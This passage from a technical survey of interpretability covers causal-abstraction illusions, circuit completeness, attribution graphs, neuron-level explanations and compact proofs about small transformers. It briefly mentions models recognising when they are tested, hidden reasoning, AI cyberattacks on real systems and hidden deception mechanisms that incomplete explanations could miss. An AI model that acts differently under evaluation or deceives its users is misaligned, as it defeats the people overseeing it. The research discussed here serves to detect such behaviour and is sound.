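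The first test used a deliberately absurd rule, in which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural ("the man is", "the woman are"). Pythia-1b does not follow this rule, but DAS still found a mapping under which swapping the subject's gender strongly affected the verb. The mapping was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two dimensions.

The second case is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. An earlier interpretability benchmark proposed that Llama 3.1 8B might do the same. If so, replacing the model's carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect reliably, but the slightly more flexible mapping could.

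The researchers then ablated the two dimensions the mapping had found. The model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model therefore seems able to add almost perfectly without the supposed carry variable. The ablation alone is not conclusive, because backup components might have compensated, as they do in the IOI circuit. However, similar mappings could also use the carry information to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which a genuine carry should not do.

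A map of the two dimensions provided further evidence. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. But in both suspicious cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that steered the output.

*Parasite Features* presents the illusions of Makelov and colleagues as a special case. The reply by Wu and colleagues does not fully answer the newer argument, because later layers may use both directions, but for different purposes. A patched activation may even resemble one that occurs naturally for other inputs, so checking for unnatural activations can miss the problem. The argument's weak point is that the paper leaves the notion of "causally unrelated" partly informal. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English grammar, but an analyst studying an unfamiliar behaviour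 may not know which directions should be independent.

### Perfect alignment

An IIA of 100% means that, for the inputs and interventions tested, the algorithm correctly predicts how the network's answer changes. This establishes more than matching outputs does, and it gives the analyst a way to control the network. It does not establish whether the network uses the same steps when nobody intervenes. The analyst can help answer that by ablating the proposed variable, testing new kinds of input and repeating the search on a network with random weights. If the random network also scores 100%, the original score is weak evidence about what training produced.

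*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when a network and an algorithm agree exactly under corresponding interventions, this may not show where the network represents each variable. There may also be several suitable mappings between the two, or several algorithms that align with the same network.

The choice of inputs can hide a mistake too. Suppose a neuron in the adding network holds $a+b$, but $b$ is zero in every test. An explanation in which the neuron holds only $a$, and the network adds $b$ and $c$ later, would have an IIA of 100%. If the neuron's value on (10, 20, 30) were swapped into a run on (1, 2, 3), this explanation would predict 10 + 2 + 3 = 15, but the network would output 33.

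## Completeness

An explanation is complete if it leaves out nothing that contributes to the behaviour. Completeness can concern parts, inputs or depth, and an explanation can be complete in one of these respects but have large gaps in the others.

An explanation is *complete in parts* if it omits no component that contributes to the behaviour. The IOI circuit would fail this requirement if a 27th head also helped to produce "Mary". An explanation is *complete in inputs* if it holds over the whole input domain, not just the sentences tested. It is *complete in depth* if it explains how every unit in it works. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or what the MLPs and layer normalisation contribute, and adding more heads to their circuit would not fill those gaps.

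Inputs that an explanation doesn't cover are easy to overlook when it doesn't state its domain. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated "Mary", the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". The sentences they used to find the circuit never repeat both names, so their analysis doesn't cover this case. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests for such gaps by taking circuits found on one version of the IOI task and scoring them on others, such as passive sentences or sentences with three people. A circuit's score varied considerably between versions.

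### The subset test

Wang and colleagues introduced a test for parts missing from an explanation, which they motivate with an example. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, side by side, and gives the right answer if either works. An explanation that includes only $C_1$ has perfect output faithfulness but omits half of the mechanism.

To detect this, the analyst damages the circuit and the model in the same way and checks whether they still behave alike. Let $M$ be the model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference. For every subset $K$ of the circuit's components, the incompleteness score

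$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means that the analyst has knocked out the components in $K$. In the example, knocking out $C_1$ leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still gets the right answer from $C_2$. The score is therefore large, and the explanation fails.

With 26 heads there are about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups such as the name movers, and subsets that a greedy search built one component at a time to maximize the score. The random subsets and whole groups gave small scores, but the greedy search reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the test in its strict form. The failure doesn't show what is missing, because the worst subsets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

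Goodfire's *interpreting lm parameters* applies a similar worst-case standard to a different kind of explanation, which splits a model's weights into simpler pieces. Earlier versions of the method ablated randomly chosen pieces. The newer version also requires the remaining pieces to reproduce the model's output when an adversary chooses which pieces to ablate.

When Wang and colleagues applied the subset test to their circuit, they knocked out only attention heads and left the MLPs running in both the circuit and the model. A circuit could therefore pass the test for every subset of heads and still omit everything the MLPs contribute.

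### Backup heads and self-repair

One test for missing parts is to remove the whole circuit from the model and check that the behaviour disappears. This is the case of the subset test where $K$ is the entire circuit. On its own, it is much weaker than the full subset test, as the backup name mover heads show.

Wang and colleagues discovered these heads when they knocked out all the name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started copying the right name. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues picked the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the knockout and called them backups. Before the knockout, only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers. Two others had attended equally to both names, and the remaining two had favoured "John". Wang and colleagues suspect that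 self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test this.

The simpler circuit has the name movers and S-inhibition heads but no backup heads. It should pass the removal test, because removing all of it from the model should destroy the behaviour. The backup heads would still be there, but without the S-inhibition heads they would lose the signal that identifies which name to avoid.

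The simpler circuit fails the subset test when $K$ is the set of name movers. Without them, the model keeps 95% of its logit difference, about 3.4. The simpler circuit has no other heads that copy names, so its logit difference should be close to zero. Wang and colleagues found large gaps between this circuit and the model, both with whole groups of heads and with random subsets, even though its output matched the model's more closely than the full circuit's did.

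The removal test is weak because any set that contains one indispensable component will pass it. For example, GPT-2 small can't do the task without its MLPs after the first layer, so the set of those MLPs would pass as a "circuit" with no attention heads. The test can also wrongly reject components that the model normally uses, if removing them makes other components take over.

The backup heads contribute little when GPT-2 small runs normally, so an explanation of the undamaged model could reasonably omit them. But an explanation that also predicts what happens after someone disables a name mover has to include them. The claim specification should list the permitted interventions to make clear whether the backup heads are required.

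### Replacement models and error terms

Explanations built from learned features have a different completeness problem, because the features only approximate the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) measures how much the approximation misses.

Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active at each token. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly demanding, since they included only those that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

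To study a single prompt, they add an error term at every layer:

$$y^l = \hat{y}^l + e^l$$

Here $y^l$ is the real MLP output at layer $l$, $\hat{y}^l$ is the transcoder's approximation, and $e^l$ is the difference between them. The corrected replacement model also keeps the original attention patterns and normalisation factors, so it gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This agreement is not evidence for the explanation, because the same correction would produce it even if the transcoder always output zero. The error terms do, however, show what the transcoder leaves unexplained.

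The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are input tokens, active features, error terms and possible output tokens. Its edges show how strongly one node directly affects another. Error nodes affect other nodes but have no incoming edges, because the explanation doesn't account for them.

Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. Both use the absolute strengths of the edges, scaled so that the edges into each node add up to one. The *completeness score* is the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come directly from errors, with more weight on the nodes that matter most to the output. The *replacement score* is the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens without meeting an error node. If $A$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the influence along paths of every length is

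$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

and the replacement score is the sum of the entries of $B$ that link input tokens to the output.

Suppose an input token affects an output through a chain of two features, and each feature and the output get 80% of their input from the previous node and 20% from errors. The completeness score is 0.8, but only $0.8^3$, or about 51%, of the influence on the output comes from the input token.

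For one example prompt, the graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores probably differ more because small gaps at each step compound over longer paths. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. Raising the completeness scores to these powers gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, which are close to the replacement scores.

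Ameisen and colleagues make graphs readable by removing the least important nodes, which lowers the scores further because the removed nodes count as errors. On a prompt about an acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27.

A graph could also have a perfect completeness score and still omit the most interesting step, because fixed attention patterns don't count as errors. The graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why it moves. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because "Aunt" came just before it.

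Each graph also covers only one prompt, and the method works much worse on some prompts than on others. For a malware request disguised with odd capital letters and scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

### Every weight in a one-layer transformer

In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic came much closer to a complete description, but for a tiny model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters. It describes the model in terms of tokens, positions, transcoder features and output logits. *Virtual weights* connect these units, each giving the direct effect of one unit on another through the residual stream. These weights are the same for every prompt, unlike the edges of an attribution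 graph, and some of them determine where the heads attend. Together, the weights reproduce the model exactly, apart from one error term for the transcoder.

The description covers every input and nearly every part of the model, but it has about 331 million weights, more than 100 times the model's parameter count. Many of these weights are misleading. For example, the token "IN" has its largest direct weight to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight seems to be a side effect of fitting many connections into a small residual stream, and other parts of the model normally outweigh it.

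Turner and colleagues removed the weights with the least effect on the output. Removing 70% of them raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a training loss of about 3.33. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats, but still left about 50 million of the 331 million weights. When the pruned description was about as small as the original model, it performed much worse. In a random sample, about 48% of the weights improved the model's predictions on average, so Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of ranking these weights would make the description much smaller, and think the units themselves need to change.

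The work also raises the question of what to do with weights that make the model worse. Removing them might give a cleaner account of what the model has learned, but an explanation of what the model does has to keep them because they contribute to its mistakes.

In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights must be zero. As Turner and colleagues describe the work, they then pruned these models to find a small circuit for each task. Sparser models were easier to interpret but less capable, though this trade-off was less severe in larger models. Drori replicated the work and found that the circuits could be small and interpretable but still unfaithful to the model's computation. Even faithful circuits explain models built to be easy to explain, and existing models may work differently.

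### Programs in place of attention patterns

An explanation of attention would fill the gap that attribution graphs leave. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write short Python programs that predict where each attention head attends. The language model saw examples of a head's attention weights, wrote a function that takes a sentence and returns a full table of weights, and could revise it once after seeing the function's best and worst predictions. The final library had 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, and cost about $150 to produce.

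Hayes and colleagues measure how well a program fits a head by the overlap between the real weights $A_{ij}$ and the predicted weights $\hat{A}_{ij}$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the program predicts 1 and 0, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or about 54%. For GPT-2 small, the average overlap with the best program in the library is 69% in the main results and 61% in an appendix. For about 96% of its heads, the best program was written for a different head.

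A program can also replace the head's attention pattern while the rest of the model runs normally, which tests whether the errors matter. Replacing 25% of the heads, starting with those that fitted best, raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests held up until programs had replaced 30–40% of the heads.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs almost completely capture what these heads do, but their comparison with deleting the heads weakens this conclusion. Many heads mostly attend to the first token in the text, and deleting them barely affects the model. In TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), deleting the best-fitting heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs until about a quarter of the heads were gone. In GPT-2 small and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the programs did better than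 deletion whatever share of heads was replaced. The programs clearly contain some useful information, but the share of heads replaced overstates how much of the model's computation they explain.

The programs also omit parts of the mechanism. A real head computes its attention pattern by comparing vectors that earlier layers have built, whereas the program uses only the text, so it can predict the pattern without describing how the model computes it. The program also does not explain what information the head copies, or anything about the MLPs.

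### Neurons and the text used to test them

For the MLPs, several researchers have recently returned to individual neurons. Neurons are real parts of the model, so a complete list of them needs no error term. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable and that researchers had misread the evidence against this.

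In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. For each token, they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When that model used the descriptions to simulate an ablated neuron's strong activations, it repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair.

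These results are impressive, but random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to Colorado, almost any description that mentions Colorado will pass. Passages about Utah would be a harder test of whether the description is precise.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model responds to inputs that look unrelated, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" for both. Shone and Dunlap also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. A complete explanation of even one fact may therefore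 have many parts, though most of them are readable.

The number of parts also grows with the size of the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model and left untouched an expert that processes every token. The post repeats the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons for each token, because it has so many more in total.

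*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post by testingthewaters (2026), raises another objection by asking which prompts and documents the Goodfire results rely on, since an explanation is most useful when it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing the method on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), strings that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt.

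The objection limits what an average can establish, though it doesn't show that the neuron descriptions fail on such text. A 2.9% rise in loss could come from small errors everywhere or large errors on rare inputs, which may be the inputs that matter most. The disguised malware request was a problem for attribution graphs for this reason. Using neurons would avoid error nodes on that request, but a neuron description based on ordinary text could still be wrong.

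### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely stopped aiming for complete explanations. In December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. It now tries to solve AI safety problems directly, choosing those where it has an advantage and measuring progress by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's Neel Nanda said that one influence was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises when someone is testing it. Such a study can be useful without a full account of the model.

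*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic a year later. The interpretability team had long aimed to fully understand how neural networks work. It now gives more priority to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so what they write may reveal less. Another is that the team increasingly has to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems.

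These are mainly arguments about how to spend limited time. They don't show that complete explanations are impossible or worthless, although it matters that two of the field's leading teams have decided other work is likely to produce useful results sooner.

Some researchers still defend the ambitious aim, including Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers. Cammarata is optimistic because, if neurons are already readable, researchers can study a network directly without first training a second model to untangle it. Hayes and colleagues hope that a complete translation into code would let people read, change and test a language model as they would any other program. testingthewaters recalls a motive that Elhage and colleagues gave in 2021, that understanding a model's mechanisms might reveal dangerous behaviour before anyone encounters it.

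How much completeness matters depends on the question. Researchers can show that a model has an internal signal for "this is a test" just by finding the signal and checking what it does. But to show that the model has no hidden mechanism for deceiving its users, they would have to rule out every part they had not explained. An attribution graph with a replacement score of 0.61 is of limited use for this, because the mechanism could be in the other 39%.

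## Short explanations and proofs over all inputs

Like the exact replay of a single run, a record of everything a model does on every possible input is faithful and complete but explains nothing. In the February 2024 talk *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross calls this the brute-force explanation and sums it up as "I ran the model". Causal scrubbing and activation patching test only for faithfulness, so they can't penalise such a record. This would become a practical problem if researchers automated the search for explanations, because a program rewarded only for matching the model could return the record.

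GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a record of its behaviour on ten-token prompts alone would need about $10^{47}$ entries. A useful explanation has to be far shorter, with fewer steps than there are inputs, so it can't deal with each input separately. It has to cover many inputs with one argument. This works only if the model treats those inputs alike for some reason, and such reasons are what people want from an explanation.

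One measure of simplicity that Ayonrinde and Jaburi list is the length of the shortest program that generates an explanation. This measure would not rule out the brute-force explanation, because "run these weights on every input" is a short program for anyone who has the weights, even though it takes a long time to run. Gross therefore measures length by the number of steps in a proof that the model performs well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider such proofs promising because they take many explanatory virtues into account.

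### A transformer that finds the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies 151 small transformers, each trained from a different random start to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and gives its answer at the last of the four positions. The 16,777,216 possible sequences are few enough to test them all. On average, the models got 99.92% of them right after training on less than 2.5% of them.

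The models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence. On the sequence [40, 62, 3, 0], nearly all the attention therefore goes to 62, and the head raises the logit for 62.

The hard cases are near-ties such as 61, 61, 62, 61, where the three 61s together get about 47% of the attention. When the head attends to only one number, that number's logit is about 22 above the others on average. In this sequence, the boosts to 61 and 62 nearly cancel, so the logit for 62 is only about 1.5 above the logit for 61, ignoring small contributions from the rest of the model. Copying also fails for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, as in roughly 0.01% of sequences.

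### From the mechanism to a guarantee

A compact proof of accuracy has two parts. The first is a general argument about a computation $C$, which takes the weights of any model with this architecture and returns a number. The argument shows that this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy:

$$C(\mathcal{M}) \le \Pr_{t}\big[\mathcal{M}(t) = \max(t)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $t$ is a random sequence. The second part of the proof is a record of running $C$ on the trained weights. The first part, the general argument, is short by comparison, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations $C$ performs.

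In the brute-force proof, $C$ runs the model on every sequence. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ operations, or 140 trillion.

The *cubic proof* uses the fact that an attention head computes a weighted average. In the sequence 3, 17, 62, 40, for example, the largest number is 62 and the last is 40. Gross and colleagues prove that the model must get this sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right. The simpler sequences have the same largest and last numbers and contain at most one other number from the original, such as 3, 3, 62, 40 and 17, 17, 62, 40. The order of the numbers hardly affects these models, so the proof can assume the worst order without lowering the guaranteed accuracy much. It checks only about a million cases, and this number grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer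 than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.953.

The *sub-cubic proofs* can't examine every combination of three numbers, so they depend much more on the mechanism. Since attention rises steadily with a number's size, a proof can group all the numbers well below the maximum and assume the most harmful of them is present. It counts a sequence as wrong if the next-largest number is too close to the maximum. It also finds the worst case for different parts of the model separately and adds the results.

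Adding separate worst cases can be very wasteful. Suppose one part contributes $y$ to a total and another contributes $-y$ plus a tiny amount that depends on $z$, where $y$ runs from 0 to 10. The total is always close to 0, but the separate minimums are 0 and about −10, because they use different values of $y$. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this waste by splitting the second part, $g$, into its average over $z$ and a remainder:

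$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f(x,y)+g(y,z)] \;\ge\; \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y)+\bar g(y)] + \min_{y,z}\,[g(y,z)-\bar g(y)]$$

In the example, the average cancels $y$, leaving only the tiny remainder. For the transformers, this trick doubles the guarantee with almost no extra computation.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 | $2^{30}$ |
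| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 | $2^{13}$ |

The reduction in computation grows with the length of the input. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, the brute-force proof would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof still guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average and takes less than two minutes.

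Random testing would give a tighter figure. After testing 10,000 random sequences, a researcher could be very confident that a typical max-of-four model is more than 99% accurate, but only on sequences drawn in the same way. The proofs bound accuracy on separate groups of sequences, so they also guarantee a level of accuracy for any other mixture of those groups, including one chosen by an adversary. The guarantee covers only the ideal network with exact arithmetic, because Gross and colleagues leave rounding errors to future work.

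### Unexplained dimensions

The last column of the table measures how much of the model a proof treats as a black box. Gross and colleagues define the *unexplained dimensionality* of a proof as the number of free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour, assuming that the structure used in the proof is right. The brute-force proof assumes no structure, so it needs 64 logits for each of the $64^4$ sequences, or $2^{30}$ numbers in total. The cubic proof splits the model into three 64 × 64 tables and two small tables for position. Together they hold 12,800 numbers, which is $2^{14}$ to the nearest power of two.

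Across the 102 proof strategies Gross and colleagues tried, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. The parts they couldn't shorten also seemed to be the parts they didn't understand. For instance, they knew that the attention head copies numbers, but not how its matrices do this with only 32 dimensions for 64 numbers, and they had to multiply those matrices out in full.

Shorter proofs also gave weaker guarantees overall, because they simplify the model more and so lose more detail. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better for models that fitted the simplification more closely. This relationship was moderate, with the fit explaining about 41% of the variation in the guarantee for the type of proof that showed it most clearly. Combining proofs of different lengths can make it seem that understanding a model worsens the guarantee. Gross and colleagues explain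 this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined.

These proofs avoid the problem of choosing replacement values for an ablation. A proof in effect replaces every unexplained part with the most harmful value it could have, which Gross and colleagues call a "pessimal ablation". The choice of replacement values therefore can't make an explanation look better than it is, but an explanation that is nearly right may get a very poor score.

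### How small errors become useless bounds

The table of attention scores in a max-of-four model is a product of four matrices. Its dominant pattern is that attention rises with the size of the number, and this pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next. The remainder looks like noise. To complete a short proof, the analyst has to show that this noise can't redirect much attention from one number to another.

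Gross worked through an example in which the noise changed the scores within any row of the table by at most about 1.85. Finding that figure requires multiplying out the matrices, the slow step that the proof is meant to avoid. A faster calculation, based on the strongest direction in the product, gives a limit of 10.7. Taking the strongest direction in each of the four matrices separately and multiplying their strengths gives 43. Using an even faster measure of each matrix's overall size gives 2,732.

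The limit of 43 covers the case where every matrix amplifies exactly the direction that the previous one amplified most. Noise rarely lines up like this, but a proof has to rule it out. Similarly, ten thousand independent errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 100 in either direction, but someone who knows only the size of each error has to allow for a total of 10,000.

When Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices separately, the guarantee they got was trivial. They suspect that many networks have no short, understandable reason why small errors don't build up across layers. If so, worst-case proofs will get worse as models get deeper, even when the explanation captures everything people care about. Gross asks whether anyone wants the noise explained. One way around the problem is to estimate average behavior instead of proving a bound on the worst case.

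### An MLP that measures areas

The max-of-four models have no MLPs, which are harder to compress because they are non-linear. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 59. Nanda and colleagues had studied a similar network, but here the attention is fixed to always weight both numbers equally.

The model places the two numbers, $a$ and $b$, on a circle and averages their positions. The midpoint lies in the direction halfway between them, so its angle is half of what the model needs for $a+b$, and the MLP has to double it. Earlier researchers ran every input to show that the MLP does this, but they didn't explain how.

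Yip and colleagues found that the neurons estimate the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $k$ is one of the model's frequencies, $c$ is a possible answer, and each neuron has its own value of $\phi$. The area is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

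This account lets an analyst bound the MLP's error without running every pair of inputs. In the main model, the bounds for the four frequencies ranged from 48% to 70% of the typical size of the integral, while the real errors were only 3% to 5%. The bounds are loose because they assume that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere, and because they ignore how crowded rectangles partly offset sparse ones nearby. Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently. The bounds apply only to the MLP's approximation of the integral, so they don't guarantee the accuracy of the whole model.

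The real logits are also much less sensitive than the simple account predicts to whether $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle. In that case, their midpoint is near the centre and has almost no direction, so the model should struggle under that account. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker signal in the same neurons, at twice the main frequency, which favours the right answer where the main signal fails.

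### Rival explanations of the same network

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to compare explanations. The networks it studied have one hidden layer and are not transformers. Each takes two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and outputs the single rearrangement equivalent to doing both in turn. Chughtai and colleagues had explained such networks as multiplying matrices that represent the rearrangements. Stander and colleagues had proposed instead that neurons respond alike to rearrangements in the same family, called a coset. Wu and colleagues found additional structure that accounts for both observations, and turned their own explanation and the coset explanation into proofs.

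A program called a verifier takes a network's weights and a description of the explanation, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. This bound must hold even if the explanation is false. Otherwise, an explanation could just be the statement that the network is 100% accurate.

The verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and measures the margin between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one. It then calculates the most that the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. For any input where the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must also give the right answer. In the idealised network of Wu and colleagues, the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so one forward pass is enough to measure it.

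The method took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but for about half it guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks did not work as the explanation described, in ways they could identify, so the failed proofs had helped them find networks they did not yet understand.

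The proof Wu and colleagues built from the coset explanation gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence against the explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic. The coset explanation describes real properties of the neurons but leaves many of the weights unspecified, so the verifier has to assume the worst case for those weights.

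Interventions can appear to support a false explanation. Stander and colleagues used a series of interventions to support the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that explanation could not be true, and the results still seemed to support it. A tight guarantee is much harder to get by accident, but it concerns only the network's accuracy and does not directly test each intermediate step.

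### Circuits that hold over whole regions

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves properties of circuits automatically, without first working out what the components do. Ordinary circuit tests use a finite set of inputs and replacement values, so a circuit that passes may fail on a slightly different input. The paper offers two guarantees against this.

A circuit $C$ is *input-robust* if it stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full model on every input $z$ in a continuous region $Z$, with the rest of the model fixed at some value $\alpha$:

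$$\|f_C(z \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } z \in Z$$

Here $f_G$ is the full model and $\bar{C}$ is everything outside the circuit. A circuit is *patching-robust* if it stays within the tolerance on a given input for any values of the outside components that the model could produce on some input in the region.

To prove these properties, Hadad and colleagues use an existing neural-network verifier, a program that checks whether any input in a region can lead to a forbidden output. Such programs examine one network at a time, but the guarantees compare two, so Hadad and colleagues join the full model and a copy of the circuit into a single network. Both halves receive the same input for input robustness and different inputs for patching robustness, where the full model supplies the values of the components outside the circuit. The verifier then checks whether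 the two outputs can differ by more than $\delta$.

The experiments used four types of image: handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs and pictures for guiding an aircraft on the ground. The search starts with the full model and removes components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the circuit still passes. The ordinary version checks that the circuit matches the model on sampled inputs, while the other version requires a proof.

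| Images | Ordinary circuits that were input-robust | Average size, ordinary and proved | Average time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 991 s |
| Aircraft guidance | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 180 s |

All the circuits from the second version were robust because the search accepts only robust circuits. The more useful finding is that the ordinary circuits often failed and that adding a few components fixed them. The ordinary search took less than a second. Circuits that Hadad and colleagues found by replacing activations with zeros or averages did somewhat better on patching robustness, but only 33% to 63% of them passed.

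These guarantees cover only small regions around particular images. Extending them to language models would be difficult. Verifiers can give exact answers for piecewise-linear networks, but attention multiplies activations together and uses exponentials, so verifiers have to approximate it with bounds that can become looser at every layer. Text is also made of discrete tokens, so almost no point in a continuous region around a token's embedding corresponds to a token.

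For transformers, the proofs of Gross and of Yip and their colleagues cover only one-layer models trained on simple number tasks. Gross and colleagues left out layer normalisation and MLPs, and Yip and colleagues fixed the attention. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with all of these parts, so a comparable proof about the IOI circuit is a long way off. (Certifying that a circuit stays the same when the data change is a separate problem.)

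### Four kinds of minimality

A proof that a circuit matches the model doesn't show that the circuit is small, since the whole model also matches itself. Researchers often ask for a minimal circuit, but Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" and illustrate them with a toy network of six nodes.

The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. It combines its nodes with XOR ($\oplus$), which gives 1 if an odd number of the values are 1, so two equal values cancel.

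$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

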